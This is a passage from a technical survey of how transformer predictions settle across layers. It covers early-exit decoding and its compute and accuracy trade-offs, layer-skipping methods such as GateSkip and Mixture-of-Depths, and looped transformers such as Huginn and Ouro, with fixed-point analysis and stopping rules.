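The low figure for determiners is partly due to chance. After Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the lens's top predictions are among the ten most common tokens. About 80% of these guesses change by the last layer, but when the final choice is "the", an early guess can match it by chance. Chance doesn't fully explain the low figure, because Gupta and colleagues found a similar difference between word types when they recorded the last time the final choice became the top prediction, a measure closer to prediction depth.

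The result also depends heavily on how researchers read the stream. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same 8,128 tokens. The paper's own method, LexFrame, runs an intermediate stream through the model's remaining layers but restricts attention in those layers. At order 0, a typical attention output replaces the real one. At order 1, the token can attend to earlier tokens, but those tokens no longer exchange information with one another. For each reading, the table shows the average share of layers in the unbroken run, counted back from the last layer, that matched the model's final prediction.

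| Method | SmolLM3-3B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 3% | 11% |
| Jacobian lens | 9% | 9% |
| LexFrame, order 0 | 58% | 58% |
| LexFrame, order 1 | 82% | 81% |

In the 32-layer OLMo3, predictions therefore settle about three layers before the end according to the Jacobian lens, and about 26 according to LexFrame of order 1. LexFrame saves no computation, because it runs the later layers to get its reading. With unrestricted attention, it would give the final answer even before layer 1, since the text alone determines the output before the model has computed it.

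### How early exit works

An early-exit rule has to decide whether to stop without knowing the final prediction. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, uses a common procedure:

1. Run the token up to a chosen layer, such as layer 14 of 28.
2. Use a trained readout, similar to the tuned lens, to turn the stream into probabilities.
3. If the probability of the top token exceeds a threshold, output that token and stop.
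4. Otherwise, run the remaining layers and use the normal prediction.

To set the threshold, Kaplan runs the full model on sample text and picks the lowest value at which, for example, 90% of the tokens predicted early are acceptable. A token is acceptable if it is among the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the full model's probability.

Other rules use the gap between the two highest probabilities, the similarity of the stream before and after a layer, or a trained classifier. The classifiers in *TIDE* (2026), for instance, detect when the stream already points in nearly its final direction.

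Kaplan compared several signals for whether the early token was acceptable, measured halfway through the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B. The top probability and the gap worked about equally well, while a simple classifier on the stream did worse. The similarity of successive streams was almost useless, with a rank correlation between −0.12 and 0.11. This is weak evidence against the simplest form of refinement, in which the stream almost stops changing once its prediction is good. But the stream could also keep changing because the model is computing information for later tokens.

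### How much can early exit save?

Suppose half the tokens in a 32-layer model exit at layer 16 and the other half run all 32 layers. The average is 24 layers, so the saving is at most 25%.

The confidence test reduces this saving because it requires multiplying the stream by the large output matrix. Kaplan estimates that in Llama 3.1 8B, this step takes about as much computation as 2.5 layers. An ordinary token then takes 34.5 layers' worth of computation, a token that exits takes 18.5, and one that fails the test takes 37 because it needs the output step twice. The average is 27.75, a saving of about 20%. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the output step takes as much computation as 9.2 layers, and the same calculation gives a saving of only 4%.

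Kaplan's own estimates are higher because they seem to count only one output step per token. For the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, Kaplan estimates a speedup of 1.14 when 26% of tokens exit at the halfway point and 1.38 when 60% do. Counting the second step lowers these to about 1.07 and 1.33. Timings on a laptop came close to Kaplan's estimates, but that test fixed the exit rates in advance instead of computing confidence for each token, so it may have left out the extra step.

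### The missing keys and values

At every layer, attention compares the current token with a "key" from each earlier token and collects the matching "values". The model stores these keys and values to avoid recomputing them. If a token exits at layer 16, its keys and values for layers 17 to 32 are never computed, so they are missing when a later token runs through all the layers.

Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, describe four usual repairs:

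| Repair | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | Resume the earlier token from its saved stream when a later token needs it | Uses up much of the saving |
| Copying the stream | Give every skipped layer the stream from the exit layer, just to compute keys and values | The keys and values are only approximate |
| Masking | Hide the token from attention in the layers it skipped | Later tokens lose information |
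| Restricting exits | Let no token go deeper than the one before it | A hard token near the end can't use the late layers |

*Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) explains that when a token exits at layer l, copying the stream means setting hᵢ = hₗ for every later layer i. *FlexEE* (2026) describes a variant that requires less computation and copies the exit layer's keys and values directly to the later layers.

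Shen and Zou instead send exiting tokens through compressed copies of the remaining layers, which store each weight in four bits and run 2.4 times as fast. The copies also produce the missing keys and values, which have an average cosine similarity above 0.97 to the normal ones. Shen and Zou report speedups of 1.53 to 2.16 times on mathematics and programming. This shows that many tokens tolerate imprecise late layers, but not that they can skip those layers, because every token still passes through all the layers in sequence.

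### What early exit does to the answers

According to Kaplan, CALM (Schuster and colleagues, 2022) established early exit for individual tokens, using a calibrated threshold, in models with separate parts for reading and writing text. LayerSkip (Elhoushi and colleagues, 2024) applied early exit to the kind of models used in today's chatbots, after retraining them with randomly dropped layers. LayerSkip can also use the early layers to draft several tokens, which the full model then checks together. This check makes drafting safer, but each accepted token has still gone through all the layers.

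More recent work reports moderate gains. Yoo (2026), in *ADEPT*, for example, gives an efficiency improvement of up to 25% for text generation.

How many tokens can exit depends strongly on the text. With the readout at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a separate threshold for each kind of text, Kaplan found these exit rates:

| Text | Tokens that could exit halfway |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 96% |
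| Extracting facts from a passage | 67% |
| Customer-service replies | 57% |
| Python functions | 29% |
| Explanations in English | 22% |
| The same explanations in Chinese | 8% |

Arithmetic seems to need the least depth, but this impression is misleading. Kaplan gave three models 60 new arithmetic problems, all of which they solved when they ran every layer. With exits at half depth, they solved far fewer:

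| Model | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of 60 | 40 of 60 |

In one problem, a car travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, and the model has to find its mileage. The full model answered 15 miles per gallon, while the early-exit version wrote "Miles: 1000" and began to repeat itself. Yet at the lower threshold, 87% of the tokens predicted early for arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B were acceptable, the highest share for any kind of text. Perhaps five of the about 200 tokens in a solution carry the answer, so errors in them barely affect an average over tokens, as with layer deletion.

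The experiment doesn't show whether the digits themselves exited too early. They may instead have run through every layer but used the approximate keys and values of earlier tokens, or followed from an earlier mistake in the text. Restoring the exact keys and values while keeping the same exits would help separate these causes.

Small errors also accumulate. When Kaplan made every token exit at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the text typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens. Its perplexity under the full model was 178, compared with 1.70 for normal output. Retraining the readout on the degraded text lowered the perplexity to 16 but extended the coherent part by only about one token.

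### Letting the model choose which layers to skip

Early exit always drops the last layers, whereas routing lets a token skip some layers and still go through later ones. In Mixture-of-Depths, which Raposo and colleagues introduced in 2024, a small router scores the tokens at a layer. Only the k highest-scoring tokens go through the layer, and the others continue along the skip connection. Choosing k in advance fixes the total computation, so some tokens have to skip the layer even if all of them are hard to predict.

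Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, avoid all-or-nothing choices during training. Their method, GateSkip, multiplies the output oₗ of each attention or MLP sublayer by a gate:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + oₗ ⊙ σ(W·hₗ + b)

Here ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and σ keeps each gate value between 0 and 1. Training rewards low gate values as well as good predictions. After training, each sublayer skips the tokens with the lowest average gate values, and the method copies their keys and values from the layer below.

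On Llama 3.2 1B, Laitenberger and colleagues report saving up to 15% of the computation while keeping over 90% of the gated model's full-computation accuracy on questions with written reasoning. The gated model scored 23.5% at full computation, 22.1% with 15% saved, and 20.4% with 20% saved. The ordinary model without gates scored 31.0%, so the gated model with 15% saved was more than a quarter less accurate than the ordinary one.

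Other methods did much worse in the same tests. CALM scored at most 3.4%, LayerSkip 10.7%, and Mixture-of-Depths 4.0% with 15% saved. Laitenberger and colleagues reran these methods themselves on a small model, so the results may not show the methods at their best.

GateSkip did better on an instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model's score on the written-reasoning questions rose from 36.5% to 49.0% before it skipped anything, and stayed at 49.0% with 20% of the computation saved. Skipping can't explain the rise, but the model evidently didn't need all of its computation for these questions. But on tests that only score given answers, the gated model fell from 46.3% to 36.7% even at full computation.

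A method that skips layers should also beat a plain model with fewer layers, which saves computation more simply. Lawson and Aitchison (2025) made this comparison in *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*. They trained 12-layer models in which a gate can send a token around the middle layers, where deletion usually does the least harm. A token that starts skipping a quarter of the way through the model misses the middle half of the layers, and later tokens can't attend to it in those layers.

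The gated models did no better than plain models of 2 to 12 layers with the same estimated computation, even though the estimate assumed the largest possible saving from every skipped layer. Without a training penalty for using layers, the gates stayed almost entirely open. These were small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, and a larger model might have more layers it could skip. Still, the result shows that redundant middle layers don't automatically make flexible skipping worthwhile.

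### Why early settling doesn't make later layers unnecessary

The layer at which a prediction becomes readable depends on the lens used to read it. Prediction depth is the layer after which the lens's top token stays the same. Neither measures how many layers causally contributed to the prediction, which researchers can only find by changing or removing layers.

For one text that OLMo3 continues with "Guardian", Gu and colleagues checked every fourth layer and found that "Guardian" was the top token from layer 20 with the Jacobian lens and from layer 24 with the logit lens. The final probabilities were 29% for "Guardian" and 22% for "Times", so raising the logit of "Times" by 0.3 would have reversed their order. Later layers can still change the gap between the two probabilities even if the top token stays the same.

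Changes in a lens's prediction are also a poor guide to what a layer contributes. Gu and colleagues removed one layer's update at a time and measured the effect on the final score of the predicted token. This effect correlated only weakly with the change that the logit lens attributed to the layer (0.08 in SmolLM3 and 0.14 in OLMo3). A layer can matter mainly through what later layers do with its update, which the logit lens doesn't capture.

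Even when the later layers wouldn't change a prediction, it is often impossible to tell without running them. Gu and colleagues set exit thresholds so that 95% of early predictions would match the final one. With those thresholds, exits based on order-1 LexFrame readings would have skipped only 42–45% of the layers, although the readings had settled over more than 80% of them. Exits based on the two lenses would have skipped at most 4%.

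Besides predicting the next token, the layers at each token also produce keys and values for all later ones. After "The capital of France is Paris", a full stop may be easy to predict, but later tokens may still need what the upper layers compute about Paris at that point. In GateSkip, the early layers used more computation on the first token and on punctuation, while deeper layers used more on content words. Punctuation may be a useful place to collect information even if it is easy to predict.

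Csordás and colleagues found that late layers have a weak effect on later tokens, but they skipped one layer at a time, so the layers above it still computed nearly normal keys and values. Early exit replaces or removes the keys and values of every layer above the exit, and their result doesn't show that this is harmless.

A token's prediction can settle late without needing deep computation. A prediction that settles at layer 20 may depend on only two or three earlier layers, with the rest adding little. A deeper model may also spread the same work over more layers, as Csordás and colleagues suggest. If relative depth stayed the same, a prediction that settled at layer 10 of a 28-layer model would settle at about layer 17 of a 48-layer model, without needing seven more dependent steps.

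## What do looped transformers show about refinement?

If the layers of a residual network all repeat the same refinement step, a single set of weights applied many times should be able to replace them. Training a network with shared weights from the start can test this fairly, but copying a layer in a finished model can't.

### Sharing blocks in an image network

Jastrzębski and colleagues shared weights between blocks of the 110-layer image network, which has three stages of 18 blocks. Within each stage, the last 13 blocks used the same weights, giving the network about as many parameters as an ordinary 38-layer one. It matched the 38-layer network on training images but did worse on new images, so the extra depth only made it overfit.

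Activations and gradients had exploded at the start of training. A block that amplifies one direction in the stream amplifies it again every time it runs, whereas separate blocks with random starting weights tend to favour different directions. To repair this, Jastrzębski and colleagues gave each use of the shared block its own batch normalization, with gains that started at 0.1 to keep the first updates small. The table shows the errors on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes:

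| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, unshared | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, shared | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 182 layers, shared | 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| 110 layers, unshared | 1.7 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

On CIFAR-10, the repaired 110-layer network achieved about two fifths of the improvement that 110 separate layers bring, but on CIFAR-100 it achieved none. One set of weights can therefore provide some of the later blocks' benefit, but it can't replace them.

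In another experiment, they took an ordinary trained network and ran its last block 20 extra times. They had to scale down the block's output to keep the activations from exploding again. With scaling, accuracy on the few borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but the loss on the whole test set increased.

### How a looped transformer works

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to transformers. The model runs one layer of attention and MLP repeatedly with the same weights. Each pass also receives a signal for the token's position and the pass number (*Universal Reasoning Model*, 2025). A learned mechanism decides when to stop. It is trained using a weighted average of all passes, with weights set by the mechanism, and a penalty for longer computation (*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, 2026). Later versions often left this mechanism out (*Universal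 Transformers Need Memory*, 2026).

Many newer models have three parts: opening layers that run once, a group of layers that runs repeatedly, and closing layers that run once. Write e for the embedded input, f for the repeated group and zₜ for the state after loop t. Some models supply the input again at every loop:

zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, e)

Others supply it only once, as the starting state:

zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁), with z₀ = e

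Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built the model known as Huginn, which uses the repeated input and starts its loop from random numbers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, built Ouro, which receives the input once. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared these and other released models:

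| Model | Layers in the loop | Other layers | Loops in training | Input supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (3.5B) | 4 | 4 | 32 on average | Every loop |
| Parcae (1.3B) | 8 | 16 | 8 on average | Every loop |
| Rec-OLMo | 6 | 8 | 16 on average | Every loop |
| Ouro (1.4B) | 24 | None | 4 | Once |
| Ouro (2.6B) | 48 | None | 4 | Once |
| LoopUS (1.7B) | 25 | 3 | Up to 20 | Once |

These models all repeat a group of layers rather than a single layer. A loop of 24 layers is as deep as some complete language models, so Ouro's success can show only that running the whole group again is useful, not that neighbouring layers all perform the same step.

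### Equal parameters and equal computation

A group of four layers that runs eight times has as many parameters as a 4-layer model but takes about as much computation to run as a 32-layer model. Looping can therefore look much better when models are compared at equal parameter counts than when they are compared at equal computation.

Looping a transformer's layers improves its reasoning without adding parameters. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* on addition, math problems and p-hop induction, which requires p lookups in a row. A k-layer transformer looped L times did significantly better than a k-layer transformer run once.

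At equal computation, the same looped model nearly matched an ordinary transformer with kL separate layers, so separate weights added little on these tasks. We would expect this if each group of layers did the same work, but the tasks also favour repetition. Adding long numbers, for example, repeats the same step for each pair of digits.

Ouro fits this pattern. Zhu and colleagues report that its 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameter versions match ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. But with four loops, they need roughly as much computation per token as ordinary models of 5.6 and 10.4 billion parameters. Much of the advantage disappears once we count computation, although the models also differ in training data.

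*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports a larger advantage on AIME 2026, a set of competition math problems. The 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro scored 26.7% after extra training, compared with 3.3% for Qwen3-4B. Ouro used about 2.6 times as much computation per token, by the same rough count. The models' reinforcement learning methods also differed, so looping may not explain the whole difference.

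Looping does not seem to help with memorized knowledge. Zhu and colleagues conclude from controlled experiments that Ouro is better at manipulating knowledge but can't store more of it. We expect a looped model to store fewer facts than an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation, because the ordinary model has several times as many weights.

### Settling at a fixed point

Suppose the state of a loop is a single number z, and each pass replaces it with 0.5z + x. With x = 1 and z starting at 0, the state goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2, which is a fixed point because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Each pass halves the error, from 2 to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

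If z starts at 10 instead, it goes to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and approaches the same value. In this simple form of refinement, the loop corrects any error in its state, wherever the error came from.

The factor 0.5 makes the loop settle. With a factor of 1, the state grows by 1 at every pass. With a factor of −1, it alternates between 0 and 1. For a state with many entries, a matrix replaces the factor, and the condition for settling is that all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude.

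Supplying the input only once creates another problem, because the loop can lose information about it. If x is only the starting value of the state z and each pass halves z, then z approaches 0 whatever x was. To preserve that information, a loop without repeated input must either keep changing its state or settle at different values for different inputs.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues followed the states of four trained models for 128 loops. The states of Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted into a looped one settled quickly, while Ouro 1.4B's kept drifting. In the converted Llama, the matrix that carries the state from one loop to the next has a largest eigenvalue magnitude of 0.48, close to the factor in the example. The layers' nonlinear updates also affect how fast the state settles.

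Each layer in the settled loops has its own fixed point. Suppose layer A turns z into 0.5z + 1, and layer B then adds 1. Starting from 0, the state after each layer goes 1, 2, 2, 3, 2.5, 3.5, and eventually alternates between 3 and 4. Layer A then subtracts 1 and layer B adds it back, so the layers still make large updates, but a full pass through the loop leaves the state unchanged.

Layers inside a loop can keep doing different jobs while the loop refines its result. Blayney and colleagues found that stages of inference repeat in every loop. In Ouro, the way attention spreads over tokens changes within each loop much as it does over the whole depth of an ordinary Llama. In the Llama converted into a looped model, the opening and closing layers still perform the first and last stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones. Huginn's pattern doesn't resemble that of any known ordinary model.

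The prediction does not have to improve at every layer. Ouro has no closing layers after its loop, so each loop ends with a state that the output matrix can convert into a prediction. Within later loops, logit-lens accuracy first falls and then rises. The early layers apparently turn the prediction back into a form that the rest of the loop can use.

### When can a loop stop?

A loop that settles offers a natural stopping rule, which is to stop once another pass barely changes the state. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, measure the change as

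r = ‖z − f(z)‖ / ‖f(z)‖

where ‖·‖ here is the size of the largest entry. (They add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The model stops when r falls below a threshold such as 0.1. In the example with a fixed point at 2, r falls from 1 to 0.33, 0.14 and 0.07, so the loop stops after the fourth pass, at 1.875.

However, a small change does not guarantee that z is close to the fixed point. The loop that replaces z with 0.99z + 0.02 also has its fixed point at 2. At z = 1 it moves only to 1.01, so r is about 0.01 and the loop stops when z is only about half the fixed-point value.

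Some states circle around a fixed point without reaching it. To prevent this, Movahedi and colleagues mix the new state with the old one:

z ← η·f(z) + (1 − η)·z

For the loop that alternates between 0 and 1, setting η = 0.5 reaches the fixed point, 0.5, in one step. The model reduces η whenever r has not improved for several passes.

The model has 7 million parameters and solved 94.2% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. TRM, a looped model of the same size with a more complicated loop, reportedly solved 74.7%. The model also learned to track successive rearrangements of five objects. After training on sequences of 32 rearrangements, it was 98.1% accurate on sequences of 128 in the A₅ version of the task, and it ran more loops for longer sequences.

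A version of TRM with an added layer for combining neighbouring tokens reached 91.4% on this task when it ran a fixed number of loops, but 65.3% when a trained component decided when to stop.

*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) adapted the model of Movahedi and colleagues to choose actions in games and robot control. The adapted model stops looping when the KL divergence between the action probabilities of two successive loops falls below a threshold. In a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, it solved about twice as many levels as an ordinary transformer with 16 times as many parameters. In the levels it solved, it ran more loops when more pushes remained.

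These experiments show that a stopping rule can match computation to difficulty in puzzles and control tasks. Movahedi and colleagues did not test their model on natural language.

### Do extra loops help?

In language models, most predictions settle early. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded when the top prediction for each token of a model's answer stopped changing. In the Ouro models, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, the predictions for 76–89% of tokens settled in the first loop. In Huginn, only 33% settled in the first loop, and it took 8 to 11 loops to reach 90%.

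The remaining tokens may still include the ones that decide the answer, but the loops did not change the top prediction noticeably more often on difficult problems. The number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH.

Olszowiec and colleagues also measured how well each loop predicts the next token of the prompt, where the correct token is known:

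| Model | Effect of further loops |
|---|---|
| Huginn | Accuracy rises from 45.4% to 62.0% over 16 loops, with nearly all the gain by loop 10 |
| Parcae, Rec-OLMo | A gain of 2–4 percentage points in the first few loops, then no change |
| LoopUS | A rise from 24.0% to 42.1% in one loop, then almost no change |
| Ouro 1.4B | Best at loop 3 or 4, with a fall from 60.5% to 58.0% by loop 6 |
| Ouro models tuned for reasoning | Best at loop 1 or 2 on most datasets, then worse |

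Only the Ouro models ran more loops than in training. Huginn's 16 loops are half its training average, so its improvement doesn't show that it can benefit from more loops than it was trained with. The decline in the reasoning-tuned models may matter less than it seems, because their extra training was for solving problems, while this test measures how well they predict the text of a question.

Blayney and colleagues cite earlier results in which Huginn's performance stayed constant or improved when it ran more loops than in training, while Ouro's got worse. They suspected that the difference depends on whether the stream settles. To test this, they trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 loops and a fixed factor scaling the state carried from one loop to the next. When the factor was 0.25, perplexity stayed steady well beyond 16 loops, but when it was 1, the stream kept growing and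 perplexity rose.

This is good evidence that settling protects a model from harm when it runs for too many loops. The extra loops still aren't useful, because a state that has stopped changing gives the same answer every time.

Extra loops help when the state has not yet settled. On the Sudoku puzzles, Movahedi and colleagues' model kept improving beyond its training depth, then levelled off. But *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) reports little gain from looping on programming tests. One version of the model averaged 62.9% with one loop, 63.2% with three and 61.7% with eight.

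### A loop that takes new steps

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, studied a task in which every intermediate result is known. The prompt lists 16 links in random order that connect 16 points in a circle. The model has to start at a given point and follow the links for up to 15 hops. In one example, four hops from 3 pass through 11, 6 and 2 and end at 9.

They compared a group of four layers looped eight times with an ordinary 32-layer transformer. Both run 32 layers, but the looped model has 3.2 million parameters and the ordinary one 25.7 million. The table shows how many of five training runs solved the task:

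| Learning rate | Looped | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary model can represent a solution, but the looped model learns it over a wider range of learning rates. Weight sharing may not be the only reason, because the looped model also received a signal indicating the current loop, and its layers' updates started at zero.

Simple classifiers could identify the looped model's intermediate points in the right order, at about one hop per loop. A model with only four loops made several hops per loop. A model with 16 loops could make 12 hops one after another, even though four hops backwards would have reached the same point. A forward pass can therefore contain many more dependent steps than the two or three recalls found in large language models, at least in a small model trained specifically for the task.

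To test whether the looped model uses these intermediate points, Sesodia and colleagues ran it on a second prompt with the same links but a different starting point. They then copied the model's state from that run into the original one, only at the tokens where the model produces its answer. In two of three training runs, when they did this after the second loop or later, the remaining loops continued from the copied point and the model always gave the second prompt's answer. In the third run, this happened only from the sixth loop onwards.

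### Refinement and dependent steps

Looping can mean two different things. Each pass can bring the same answer closer to its final value, as in the example that approaches 2, or it can use the previous result to compute something new, as in following links. Only the former is refinement. Three tests help to distinguish them:

| Test | Refinement | A new dependent step at each pass |
|---|---|---|
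| Stop early | A rough version of the final answer | An intermediate result, such as the point after two hops |
| Replace the state halfway | Later passes return to the original answer | Later passes continue from the replacement |
| Run extra passes | Little change | The model goes too far, unless it has learned to stop |

In the example that leads from 3 to 9, the state after two hops is 6, which is the exact answer to a shorter question rather than an estimate of 9. Sesodia and colleagues applied the output matrix after each loop of an eight-loop model and got the point reached after the same number of hops. This worked for every hop in only one training run per model design, so the replacement experiment is stronger evidence that the model takes dependent steps.

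Huginn's text predictions look much more like refinement. Its state settles and its accuracy rises gradually. Geiping and colleagues also report path independence, meaning that the result does not depend on the random starting state, just as the loop that reaches 2 does so from either 0 or 10.

In 2025, Lu and colleagues likewise found little evidence that Huginn works through a chain of results loop by loop. Sesodia and colleagues point out that Lu's team didn't use trained classifiers, which might have found more evidence. Huginn was also trained with a varying number of loops, which may make it less likely to learn a particular step for each loop.

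However, a loop is not necessarily refining its state just because the state settles. Suppose a loop must find every point reachable from a starting point. Each pass marks the neighbours of the points already marked, until none are left to mark. The state has then reached a fixed point, but each pass depended on the marks from the previous one. Tracking a series of rearrangements is probably similar, since longer series need more loops.

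The Sudoku and box-pushing results are harder to classify. Rusch and colleagues found that the correct future pushes became easier to read from the state with each loop. The model may be improving a rough plan for the whole puzzle or working out the pushes one after another. Replacing part of the plan halfway through would help show which.

### Do ordinary models work this way?

A looped transformer uses the same weights in every loop, so training has to find a function that works when repeated. The layers of an ordinary transformer don't have to resemble one another, so the success of trained loops doesn't show that ordinary transformers refine their answers in the same way.

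When Sesodia and colleagues' ordinary 32-layer model solved the circle task at the lower learning rate, their classifiers could not read any of the four points after the start of a four-hop question in the first 25 layers. All four became readable between layers 26 and 30. The classifiers examined only the token just before the answer, so the model may have done some of the work in earlier layers at other tokens. When the researchers also trained some of the model's intermediate layers to predict the next token, the points appeared more gradually, as in the looped model, but at uneven intervals.

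The stages of inference are also evidence against treating an ordinary model as an unrolled loop. If its layers repeated one short cycle, the stages should repeat several times across its depth. Blayney and colleagues instead found that one loop of Ouro resembles the whole depth of an ordinary model, so further loops repeat the sequence of stages that an ordinary model goes through only once.

The converted Llama is the closest link between the two designs. Its middle layers can take their own output as input, which fits the idea that they share a representation space. But the conversion involved further training, so it shows what those layers can learn to do, not that they were already refining an answer.
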